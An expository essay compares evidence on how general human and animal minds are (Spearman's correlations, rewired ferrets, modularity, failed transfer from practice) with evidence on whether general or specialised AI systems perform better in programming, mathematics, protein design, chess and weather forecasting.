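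Comparing the number of states doesn't help either, because it measures storage rather than breadth. About 400 terabytes of disks can hold 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, which is LeCun's figure for the human brain. If those disks held only chess positions and the best move in each, the count would still give them the same upper limit as a person who can cook, drive and learn Portuguese. A useful comparison would have to consider which functions each system can compute.

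Nearly all the functions that brains leave out have no description much shorter than a complete list of answers, one for each of the 2^1,000,000 patterns. Nobody could write down such a list or would want a mind that had learned it. *A discussion on the future of AI with Yann LeCun*, a blog post, describes a 2018 lecture in which LeCun himself explained that a model with unlimited freedom can't learn anything from finite data. A learner has to exclude most functions, or at least treat them as very unlikely, before it can infer anything about new cases from its experience.

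### Assumptions that evidence can change

Every learner therefore needs some assumptions about its world, as Hassabis accepts. Ebtekar and his co-authors use an imaginary population to show that evolution needs them too. Each creature has a fixed, inborn rule for responding to the numbers 0 to 18. Each day it meets a number and survives only if it repeats that number. The first three days bring 4, 8 and 11. If every possible rule was equally common at the start, only one in nineteen of the remaining creatures will get a new number right on the fourth day. But if simple rules were more common, as the authors think they were because of the chemistry of early life, many more will survive.

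If the numbers to repeat on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11, a creature that can repeat only those numbers survives just as well as one that can repeat any number. Selection on a few tasks can therefore produce a much broader ability. Deutsch thinks this happened in our ancestors, though the theorem neither proves nor refutes his view.

There might still be a deeper limit on general minds. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the no-free-lunch theorems uninteresting because a mind only needs to do well in most environments, not all. But it raises the possibility of a stronger theorem showing that it is very hard for any intelligence to generalise, though it does not prove one.

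An assumption narrows a mind less if evidence can change it. Chollet had asked whether a human brain in an octopus's body would ever learn to use its eight limbs, since the brain's built-in assumptions suit a body with hands. Yudkowsky replied that the brain's system for controlling movement might be like the rule that always gives heads a 73% chance, in which case it could never adapt. Or it might be like Laplace's rule with a head start of 72 heads and 26 tails, which also begins at 73%. On a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, that estimate would typically fall to about 13% after a thousand flips and 8% after ten thousand. He said that which of the two rules the system resembles is an empirical question. In either case, he expected people to do better at steering an octopus-like robot from a console with simple controls, because they could use their other learning abilities, as they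 do when they drive cars and fly aircraft.

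## The evidence on how general human minds are

Psychologists and biologists have argued for more than a century about whether the human mind is a general ability or a collection of specialised ones. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and parts of a young brain can take on functions they don't normally perform. But some human abilities seem to be inborn and specialised, and practising one difficult skill rarely makes people better at unrelated ones.

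### Spearman's correlations

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared pupils' results in four school subjects with their musical talent and their ability to tell apart two nearly identical notes. He calculated the correlation between each pair of abilities, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 means that they have no tendency to do so.

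| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All 15 correlations were positive. Musical talent even had a closer link with classics than with hearing small differences in pitch.

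Measurement errors make correlations between abilities look weaker than they are, so Spearman corrected for them. He divided the correlation between two abilities by √(a × b), where a and b are the correlations between separate measurements of each ability. He checked this method with a man and a woman who aimed at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Both often missed, and the numbers they hit correlated at only 0.52. The man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. The corrected correlation is 0.52 ÷ √(0.74 × 0.36), or almost exactly 1, which is correct because both were aiming at the same bands.

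When Spearman applied the correction to groups of abilities, he again got a correlation of about 1. The sensory abilities seemed to share the same thing that the school subjects shared. Only very similar studies, such as Latin grammar and Latin translation, shared something extra. He concluded that different kinds of intellectual activity all draw on "some common fundamental Function", though he allowed that it might be a group of functions and that his law needed far more evidence.

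Later researchers found the same pattern in many countries. *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (2019) analysed 97 sets of test results from 52,340 people. In 71 of the sets, a single common factor emerged directly. In 23 of the other 26, the tests formed several clusters, which shared one factor. In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 tests, and all 55 pairs of tests were positively correlated.

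Psychologists usually express the strength of the common factor as the share of variance (how widely people's scores differ) that it explains. If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.4, the simplest calculation gives the factor (1 + 9 × 0.4) ÷ 10 = 46% of the variance. If the tests had nothing in common, the figure would be 10%. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) gives about 40% as typical for people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which also looks for a common factor in AI benchmarks, gives 40–60%. The average in the non-Western samples was 45.9%. The remaining variance comes from narrower groups of abilities and from what is specific to each test.

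### A common factor in pocket calculators

None of this shows how many kinds of task people can do. Suppose a shop tests a hundred calculators of the same model, with batteries in different conditions. The ones with weak batteries make more mistakes at adding, dividing and finding square roots, so a single factor explains nearly all the variance in their scores. But the calculators can only do arithmetic. If the shop fits new batteries, every calculator gets full marks and the factor disappears, although they can do the same kinds of task as before.

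Several biologists and psychologists made a similar objection to Burkart and colleagues, who treat the factor as a sign of general intelligence. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait" and argue that a pattern in scores does not justify conclusions about how minds work or evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) state their objection in the title of their reply, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*.

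Psychologists also disagree about why the scores correlate. Spearman came to believe in a single cause, which he called mental energy, and others have suggested the speed or efficiency of the brain.

Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that a common factor in test scores doesn't require a single cause. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, independent processes of equal importance, and each test uses a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 250 ÷ 500 = 0.5. A strong common factor will appear even though no single thing in the mind corresponds to it. Some real processes seem to matter for many tests, including working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. According to Burkart and colleagues, working memory's average correlation with the common factor is 0.72.

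Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, that abilities start out independent but strengthen one another as a child grows. For example, a child who knows more words finds reading easier, and reading teaches the child more words.

Krakauer therefore distinguishes the factor as a statistical regularity, which is well established, from the factor as a cause, which is only a theory. A mind with one general ability would produce correlated scores, but so would a mind with many parts if different tasks used some of the same parts or if the parts helped one another develop.

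### Mice, monkeys and apes

If general intelligence evolved, other animals might have some of it too. Much of the evidence that Burkart and colleagues reviewed comes from mice. A standard set of five tasks includes finding a way through a maze, telling smells apart and learning to avoid something unpleasant. A common factor usually explained 30–40% of the variance in the mice's scores. In one experiment, it also predicted how efficiently mice searched a complicated maze and how well they worked out the meaning of a new item by ruling out familiar ones. Another team gave 43 mice 21 further tests, including running speed and balance, and found that the factor did not simply reflect fear or physical fitness.

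The results for apes are mixed. William Hopkins and colleagues gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks and found a general factor, which they found again when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. Esther Herrmann and colleagues found no general factor in 106 chimpanzees that did 15 similar tasks, but they found none in 105 two-year-old children either. *A Modular Mind?* reports no sign of a general factor in results from 99 animals of seven primate species on 17 tasks. Differences between species and between kinds of task explained most of the variance. Burkart and colleagues warn that samples of this size can easily miss a factor that exists.

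People who think minds are general find stronger support in comparisons between species. Simon Reader and colleagues collected reports of how often 62 primate species invented new behaviour, learned from one another, used tools, extracted hidden food and deceived other animals. One factor explained 65% of the variance in these five measures, and species with larger brains tended to score higher on it. If evolution had added each ability separately, we would not expect all five to increase together with brain size. This is evidence that some species are better than others at a range of things, but it can't show how wide that range is.

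### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

Neuroscientists have tested more directly whether a part of the brain can do a job other than its usual one. A relay station deep in the brain normally passes signals from the ears to the auditory cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that handles sound. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) cut off this station's usual inputs in newborn ferrets. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the station instead, so the auditory cortex received signals from the eyes as the animals grew up.

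In a normal visual cortex, cells that respond best to lines at the same angle are grouped in patches, and the patches meet in patterns like pinwheels. When the researchers showed stripes to four rewired ferrets, they found similar patches and pinwheels in the auditory cortex. The cells there were as selective about angles as cells in a normal visual cortex. But the patches were larger and less regular, with only a quarter as many pinwheels per square millimetre.

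The animals could also use what they saw. In another experiment, researchers rewired one side of ferrets' brains and trained the ferrets to respond one way to lights and another way to sounds. When only the rewired pathway could detect a light, the ferrets still gave the response they had learned for lights. They mostly failed to do so after the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones through this pathway, though their vision was less sharp than normal.

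In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer accept these results but doubt that the auditory cortex learned a new kind of work. They suggest that auditory and visual cortex process signals in similar ways, so the rewired area needed only a new input. They interpret other famous cases in the same way. When a stroke destroyed the brain area for one of a mouse's whiskers, neighbouring cells that already responded to that whisker could become more responsive, but no new cells began responding to it. Makin and Krakauer conclude that no area of cortex, at any age, can take on just any function.

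If they are right, the brain is less flexible than many people believe, but the ferrets still show a limited kind of generality, because the same tissue could process either sound or light. This tells us little about how many tasks a whole animal can learn, because the rewired ferrets used an unusual part of the brain to see, which ordinary ferrets can also do.

### The case for evolved modules

In his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor described a much less flexible kind of mental process, which he called a module. A module handles one kind of information, works quickly and automatically, develops without teaching, and isn't affected by the person's other knowledge. Optical illusions are the standard example of this last property. Someone who has measured two lines and knows they are equal may still see one as longer.

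Fodor applied the idea mainly to perception and language. Some evolutionary psychologists went further and argued that the whole mind consists of modules, including ones for recognising faces, catching cheats and predicting how objects move. *A Modular Mind?* mentions two kinds of evidence for specialised systems in people. Some abilities develop unusually early, and brain damage can destroy one ability while sparing others.

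According to the evolutionary argument, an animal with an all-purpose mind and no built-in preferences would have to work out which of countless sights and sounds mattered, and which of countless actions to try, before a predator reached it. Evolved shortcuts make this manageable. For example, animals readily learn to associate a taste, but not a sound, with later sickness. Some shortcuts are very rigid. A digging wasp measures a hole before placing a larva and some prey in it, and has to restart the whole sequence if anything interrupts it.

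Burkart and colleagues agree that every mind needs shortcuts but argue that these don't have to be complete modules. For example, a young ape can narrow down what to learn about by paying attention to whatever its mother is handling, but what it learns can differ between groups. Chimpanzees from tool-using groups automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other groups do not.

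Such learned habits can look like evolved modules. With enough practice, people play chess or solve equations quickly and with little effort, though nobody is born with a module for algebra. Burkart and colleagues call these skills "secondary modules" and note that even face recognition depends partly on experience. We therefore can't tell whether an ability evolved just by observing that it is fast and automatic.

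### Four cards and a cheat

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, looked for a module in logical reasoning, which many people would consider a general ability. They used Peter Wason's puzzle, in which four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must say which cards they need to turn over to check that every card with a D has a 3 on the back. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Usually fewer than a quarter of people get this right.

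Most people do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18 and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16. They check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. Cosmides found that people also did well with unfamiliar customs, such as a rule that only men with a tattoo may eat cassava root. She and Tooby concluded that people have a specialised ability to detect cheats, who take a benefit without meeting its conditions.

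Critics have proposed less specialised explanations. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak argued that people learn from everyday life how permissions and obligations work. Dan Sperber and colleagues got most people to solve some versions unrelated to cheating by choosing a context that made the relevant cases easy to think of. Fodor objected that the two puzzles differ because one is about whether a rule is true and the other about who is breaking it.

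The experiments show that people reason far better about some subjects than others, which a completely general reasoner would not do. It is much less clear whether an evolved module is the reason. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention other ways human abilities are uneven. We learn language easily but struggle with abstract logic, we can hold very little in mind at once, and we soon lose skills we don't practise.

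### Toddlers and chimpanzees

In 2007 Herrmann and colleagues compared 105 children aged about two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. All did the same 16 tasks. Some were about the physical world, such as remembering where a reward was, comparing quantities and choosing a suitable tool. Others were social, such as learning a solution by watching someone, following a gaze and understanding what a person intended. According to Burkart and colleagues, the children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did better than both kinds of ape on the social ones.

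The result suggests that humans begin with a particular talent for learning from others, because if they were simply more intelligent than apes in every way, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task. Critics point out that the tests were unfair to the apes, who had to watch and understand members of another species. The children were also very young. By age ten, they would easily beat any chimpanzee at comparing quantities, because other people would have taught them to count.

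Another experiment seemed to show that chimpanzees are better than people at one kind of memory. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa, of Kyoto University, flashed five numerals on a touchscreen for about a fifth of a second and then covered them with white squares. Participants had to touch the squares in numerical order. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu succeeded about 80% of the time, while university students succeeded about 40% of the time.

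But Ayumu had practised a great deal and the students had not. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns later found that people could match Ayumu after practice, and Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two students who did substantially better. The original comparison is poor evidence that people lack an ability chimpanzees have. People's improvement with practice is also a small example of human breadth, since nothing in our evolutionary past required us to memorise numerals on a screen.

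### Practice that does not carry over

Psychologists have found little "far transfer", their term for getting better at one task by practicing a very different one. Many parents and schools have hoped that chess or music lessons would have this effect, and companies promise it when they sell memory games.

In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined results from 87 publications on working memory training. They found that trainees got better at tasks similar to the ones they had practised. But when the comparison group had also done some kind of training, they found no convincing evidence that trainees improved in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic. The comparison group matters because people often do better when they are excited about a new activity or expect it to help.

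Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reached similar conclusions about chess and music. They found moderate benefits from chess lessons across 24 studies, but few of those studies compared chess with another new activity. They later analyzed 54 studies of music lessons, with almost 7,000 children, and found almost no benefit in the best-designed studies. Burkart and colleagues are more hopeful. They cite reviews in which some memory training raised general intelligence, but they add that people may only have learned better strategies.

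This is strong evidence against the idea that practising one skill strengthens the mind in general. It is weaker evidence against a general ability to learn, because someone can learn chess, the violin and Portuguese without any of them making the others easier. Some basic skills, such as reading, do help with many others. But if most skills have to be learned separately, a person has time to learn only a small fraction of the skills that people can learn.

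### Culture, tools and teaching

Many of these skills are beyond what one person could invent alone. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans thrive in so many environments mainly because they inherit knowledge from earlier generations. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where people had lived for thousands of years. The local Yandruwandha people ate cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers ate nardoo too, but they did not prepare it the local way, which removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1, and they grew weaker and died.

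In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that culture also gives us some of our ways of thinking, including the ability to imitate others and to understand what they have in mind. She compares these abilities to reading, which is far too recent to have evolved but becomes fast and automatic with practice. If she is right, some of the abilities that look most like evolved modules are skills children learn from the people around them.

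Burkart and colleagues suggest that social learning also helped general intelligence to evolve. A large brain uses a lot of energy and takes a long time to mature, so it is worth having only if it helps an animal survive. An animal that learns from others can acquire useful skills more reliably than one that has to discover everything itself. Species that are good at social learning can therefore evolve larger brains. Consistent with this, primates with larger brains also learn more from one another, but the correlation doesn't show which came first.

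This breadth depends on both human culture and the mind's ability to learn from it. Burke and Wills were intelligent, but their intelligence alone was not enough to keep them alive. A baby from any part of the world could have grown up among the Yandruwandha and learned to prepare nardoo, or grown up in London and become an accountant.

### Broad learning with strong biases

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) offers an explanation of why human minds are both broad and strongly biased. He starts from three limits everyone faces: a short life, a single brain, and no way to copy its contents into another.

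A human life lasts less than a million hours, so people have to learn from little data. Griffiths estimates that speaking all the text used to train GPT-3 would take more than 5,000 years. People also have to learn some things from few examples to survive, such as how to recognise a tiger. They therefore need what computer scientists call inductive biases, which are anything besides the data that influences a learner's conclusions. Griffiths compares evolution to the pre-training of an AI model, because evolution gives each person a head start on what humans usually need to learn.

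People each have only one brain, so they also have to limit how much thinking they do. A computer with an enormous table of solutions can solve any Rubik's cube in 20 moves or fewer. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, but they use methods that fit in a short booklet, with intermediate goals such as completing one side. The same limit explains LeCun's example of chess.

The third limit makes language, teaching and writing valuable, because they are the closest people can come to copying knowledge between brains. They also let people divide work, so each person can spend more time learning one part of it.

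Griffiths acknowledges that other animals face the same limits. An octopus, for example, has a short life and only one body to learn with, but it has no schools. The limits can therefore explain why human intelligence takes the form it does, but not why humans can learn so much more than other animals. In The Guardian's *Will human minds still be special in an age of AI?* (2026), Griffiths points to the world in which our brains evolved, which presented people with so many different challenges that they became "just well enough equipped" to learn what they might have to do in a lifetime.

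The evidence suggests that the human mind lies between one made only of modules and one that learns everything equally well. Burkart and colleagues describe such a mind, in which some skills come from evolved modules and others from general learning, and the balance varies between species. Kelly and LeCun are right that evolution has strongly shaped human thinking, but it left us able to learn many things our ancestors never needed. It also made some things much harder to learn than others. For example, a child can pick up any human language without lessons but needs years of teaching to do long division.

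## Whether specialised AI systems outperform general ones

Engineers can choose how broad to make an AI, whereas evolution set the breadth of the human mind. Kelly wrote in 2017 that "you can't have a general multi-purpose unit outperform specialized functions". Goldfeder and colleagues hold much the same view, so they want separate AIs for tasks such as predicting protein shapes and folding laundry. So far, general models have overtaken specialised ones in programming contests and some kinds of protein design, but specialised models still lead in chess and in predicting protein shapes.

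### What tasks lose and gain by sharing a network

A neural network that learns two unrelated tasks has to fit both into a limited number of weights. The tasks can also interfere with each other, which researchers call negative transfer.

A conflict between tasks may disappear in a larger model. Suppose a tiny model has one weight, and task A goes best when the weight is 3 and task B when it is 5. Training on both tasks moves the weight to about 4, so the model does worse at each task than a model trained on that task alone. If the model also has a second weight that is used only for task B, it can do both tasks perfectly with the first weight at 3 and the second at 2, because the two add up to 5 on task B.

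In 2019, Naveen Arivazhagan and colleagues at Google trained one translation model on 103 languages. Translation improved greatly for languages with few example sentences, because the model could apply what it had learned from other languages, an effect called positive transfer. Languages with plenty of examples did worse than in models trained on a single language pair, but larger versions of the shared model recovered much of the lost quality. Researchers found a similar pattern in robotics in 2023. A shared model trained on data from many laboratories' robots outperformed the laboratories' own models where they had little data, but only a much larger shared model did so where they had a lot.

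Transfer can also occur between fields that seem far apart. OpenAI built a specialised protein model, GPT-4b micro, for work with the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences. According to a passage quoted in the forum thread *Accelerating life sciences research*, the developers started with a smaller version of the general model GPT-4o, "to take advantage of GPT models' existing knowledge", and then trained it further. That was a reasonable bet, but measuring how much the earlier training helped would require a comparison with a model trained from scratch.

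Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that generality increases the computation needed for planning. They cite a 1994 proof by Tom Bylander that even a simple kind of planning problem is intractable in the worst case. If 30 facts about the world can each be true or false, the world can be in more than a billion states, and with 60 facts, more than a billion billion. A specialised agent can ignore most facts and consider only a few kinds of action. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that broad generality "has no reason to be computationally cheap".

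Specialised systems do have an advantage over an agent that has to consider everything at once. But a robot that can both cook and drive does not have to account for traffic while it fries an egg. It has to recognise which job it is doing and then ignore whatever doesn't matter to that job, as a specialised system would. That recognition takes some computing and can go wrong, but it is much easier than planning for every possible environment at once.

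### Organisms, sliders and birth canals

Biology seems to support the case for specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the ecologist Matthew Forister and his co-authors, who wrote that a generalist organism has traits suited to various environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. Natural selection therefore tends to favour organisms closely suited to local conditions. Goldfeder and colleagues expect markets to favour specialised AI systems in the same way, because customers will abandon a model that costs too much or makes too many mistakes at the job they need done.

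The neuroscientist Erik Hoel extended Kelly's argument with a similar analogy. He compared a superintelligent AI to a "superorganism" that could outdo each living thing in its own habitat, and argued that no such creature could exist. He also described mental abilities as sliders, most of them connected so that raising one lowers others. On this view, a broad AI would lose to specialists that had given up other abilities to be better at one.

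The blogger Kaura answered both men in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, arguing that many limits on human intelligence come from having a body. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, a larger brain would need more energy, and nerve cells much smaller than ours would fire at random. Evolution also rewarded people for getting on with their group, which is sometimes easier to do without reasoning well. Engineers building a computer have none of these problems. Kaura adds that people who are better at one kind of mental task are usually better at others too, which is the opposite of what we would expect if improving one ability weakened another. A machine could also change its style of thinking to suit each task.

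Kaura's argument is a good reply to anyone who treats the limits of brains as limits on AI. It does not show where AI's own limits are, which Kaura says nobody knows. The correlations between abilities are weaker evidence than Kaura suggests, because two abilities can rise together across a population even if improving one in a particular brain would damage the other.

A more basic weakness of the analogy with organisms is that a computer can switch programs, while a polar bear can't swap its thick fur for thin fur in the Sahara. Evolution also doesn't always favour specialists. Rats and crows eat almost anything and live almost everywhere, while giant pandas depend on bamboo.

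### A general model against a tuned one

Programming contests allow an unusually direct comparison of specialised and general systems, because OpenAI has built both. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of the company's language models. o1 was a general model that reasoned step by step before answering. o1-ioi was o1 with extra training in programming and a human-designed strategy for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. o3 was o1's general successor.

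Under the hand-built strategy, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for every part of every problem. The system ran them on test inputs that the model had also written, grouped programs that gave identical outputs, and ranked the groups. It then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest parts. The strategy earned 213 points. OpenAI calculated that submitting 50 programs at random would have earned 156.

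| System | Rating on Codeforces | Points at IOI 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, without the strategy | 1807 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, with the strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests and rates entrants. OpenAI estimated the models' ratings by simulating past contests. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a gold medal required about 360 points. OpenAI later tested o3 on the same problems, with the same limit of 50 submissions per problem. o3 wrote about a thousand programs for each problem, and OpenAI simply submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation.

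During training, o3 developed its own way to check its programs, so nobody had to design a separate procedure for this. When it could not easily tell whether a fast program was correct, it often wrote a slow, simple program for the same problem and compared the two programs' answers.

These results support both sides. Specialising raised o1's rating by 541 points, and o3, the next general model, then gained another 510 without a contest strategy. But OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing power than o1, and the version that took the IOI test had also seen newer data. The comparison therefore shows that a better general model can overtake an older specialist, but not how well o3 would have done if OpenAI had specialised it too.

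Other developers still specialise, which is a way for teams without the strongest general model to catch up. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a strategy much like o1-ioi's. They generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour and ranked the groups. With this method, the freely downloadable model gpt-oss-120b reached a gold-medal score at IOI 2025. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a full course of specialised training, with selected problems, artificial examples of reasoning and rewards for programs that run correctly.

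### From formal proofs to ordinary English

AI developers moved from specialised to general systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in one year. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the contest's six problems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People first translated the problems into formal language. The systems solved four problems and earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. They took up to three days on some problems, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

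On the problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind used Deep Think, a version of its general language model Gemini, and OpenAI used an experimental language model. Each model solved five of the six problems and earned 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems in English and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose within the contestants' time limits.

DeepMind had given Gemini extra training in mathematics, a collection of good solutions and some general hints for the contest. Specialised provers had improved as well. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five of the 2025 problems. So the general models had caught up with the best specialised systems but not overtaken them. The general models' clearest advantage was that nobody had to translate the questions for them.

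### Proteins from a general model

Proteins are a harder test for Kelly's critics, because Goldfeder and colleagues chose protein folding as their model case of successful specialisation. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold, DeepMind's specialised system, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Protein designers work in the other direction. They start with a job, such as attaching to a molecule involved in a disease, and look for a new protein that will do it.

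In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In one experiment, GPT-6.2 received the shapes of five target proteins and designed small proteins to attach to them. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, including at least one for each target.

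凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares the 10.9% success rate of GPT-6.2's protein designs with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different sets of targets. GPT-6.2 designed the protein shapes, but specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test, so the 10.9% is the success rate of the general and specialised models together.

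In a second experiment, the models rewrote the sequences of existing antibodies. Of 182 new versions of the target-binding parts of six small antibodies, 128 (70%) worked. Of 272 redesigned fragments of antibodies used as medicines, 179 (66%) still attached to their targets. These rates are much higher than in the first experiment, but the models were altering proteins that already worked.

The computer tests favoured the general models more strongly. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists results that include these:

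| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a required fragment | 43.7% | RFdiffusion, 27.8% |
| Design a protein with a required overall shape | 18.9% | Proteina, 17.1% |
| Predict how a small molecule fits a protein | 93% | DiffDock-L, 50% |

The 43.7% came from an internal research model that OpenAI had not released, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on that task. OpenAI also warned that the models might have memorised parts of some tests. Even so, these results contradict Kelly's rule as he stated it, because a general model did better than systems built for the job. Some of the specialised systems it beat were not the newest, such as RFdiffusion, which dates from 2023.

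### Where specialists still lead

oaoage reports that, in the same set of tests, the GPT-6 models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, the task AlphaFold was built for. Goldfeder and colleagues could cite this result in their favour. OpenAI's own experiment relied on specialised structure predictors to sort good designs from bad ones.

Chess is a clearer case of a specialised system outperforming general ones. A dedicated engine such as Stockfish examines millions of positions a second and scores them with a small neural network trained only on chess. A language model that writes out its reasoning could never check that many. In August 2025, o3 won a chess tournament for language models held by Kaggle, Google's data science site. Magnus Carlsen, commenting on the final, guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1200, which is ordinary for a club player.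 By the usual rating formula, a player at that level could expect to win about one in 12,000 games against Carlsen, who has no realistic chance against Stockfish.

Weather forecasting also depends on specialised models. DeepMind's GraphCast learned from 39 years of weather records and can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. In 2023 its developers reported that it beat the leading European physics simulation on 90% of 1,380 measures. It predicts conditions at more than a million points around the globe, which would be awkward to express in sentences. When a chatbot answers a question about the weather, it has normally looked up a forecast from a specialised system.

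These three fields each have an exact measure of success and a great deal of data in a form unlike ordinary text, and they all benefit from fast numerical calculation. A specialised system can be designed around all of these features.

But "specialist" is a relative term. Microsoft's Aurora, described in Nature in 2025, is much narrower than a chatbot but broader than a model made only for forecasting waves. Its developers trained it on many kinds of atmospheric data, then adapted it to separate tasks. It forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the tracks of tropical storms better than existing systems.

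Even within protein research, the narrowest system isn't always the best. AlphaFold 3's developers reported that it predicted how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules more accurately than tools made for one kind of pairing. According to the podcast Latent.Space, ESMFold2, a broad protein model from the research organisation Biohub, can beat specialised systems at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets. *AMix-2* (2026) combines proteins and ordinary language in one model, meant to replace separate models for understanding and designing proteins. A wider range of related tasks seems to have helped in these cases.

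### Specialised parts inside one model

Many large language models use mixture of experts, the design that Kelly compared to Minsky's society of minds. Some layers of the network consist of many smaller networks, the experts, and a part called the router chooses a few of them for each piece of text. The layer's output is:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) × Eᵢ(x), summed over all the experts

Here x is the input, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives that expert. The weight is zero for every expert the router did not choose, so the computer does not have to run them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token.

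Goldfeder and colleagues see this design as an acknowledgment that uniform networks can't do everything well. They write that such models only seem general and "achieve their best performance through internal specialization". However, when the developers of Mixtral, another model of this type, checked which experts handled which texts, they found no obvious division by subject. The choice of expert seemed to depend more on features such as grammar. The experts also learn together and share the rest of the network, so none would work alone as a specialised product.

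The mixture-of-experts design weakens the argument that limited capacity favours specialised systems. A model with more experts can store more skills with little extra calculation per word, so the added breadth mainly requires more memory.

### General systems that use specialists

A general model can also use a separate specialised program. An AI agent with access to a computer can run Stockfish when asked for the best move in a chess position, and report the answer. OpenAI says that its general model GPT-6 Astra can work directly in professional scientific software to inspect data and explore results. The Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro*, a language model that reasons about what proteins do, is more closely connected to a specialised model. It takes in the numerical descriptions of proteins that the specialised model ESM3 produces, so its developers did not have to teach it protein biology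 from scratch.

Some general models can also build specialised AI systems. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which looked for biological dangers, found that OpenAI's model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and carrying out protein design workflows. An AI that can write a specialised program when it needs one does not have to hold every skill in its own weights.

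Whether this refutes Kelly depends on what counts as one entity. Stockfish still chooses the chess move, so the best component for the job is a specialist. But the whole system, which the general model controls, plays chess as well as Stockfish and can also discuss the game in Portuguese. We usually give people credit for work they do with tools, as when an engineer designs a bridge using a computer to calculate the load.

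Kaura made a similar argument against Hoel's prediction that specialists would drive out generalists. Someone or something has to combine the outputs of many specialised systems, and a capable general AI might do that better than people can. The specialists would then be its tools rather than its competitors. This only works if the general model can select the right tool and detect wrong results. Using a general model as an intermediary also adds time and expense, which a customer who only wants chess moves has no reason to accept.

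### What the bitter lesson implies

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers keep making the mistake of building their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helps for a while, he wrote, but then general methods that can use more computing power, mainly search and learning, do much better. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

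Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's argument but reject the common interpretation that broad models will eventually replace specialised ones. They distinguish engineers' knowledge of a subject from a system's focus on it. They argue that a system for predicting how proteins fold "still benefits from focusing specifically on proteins", even though engineers may need to know less and less about proteins to build it.

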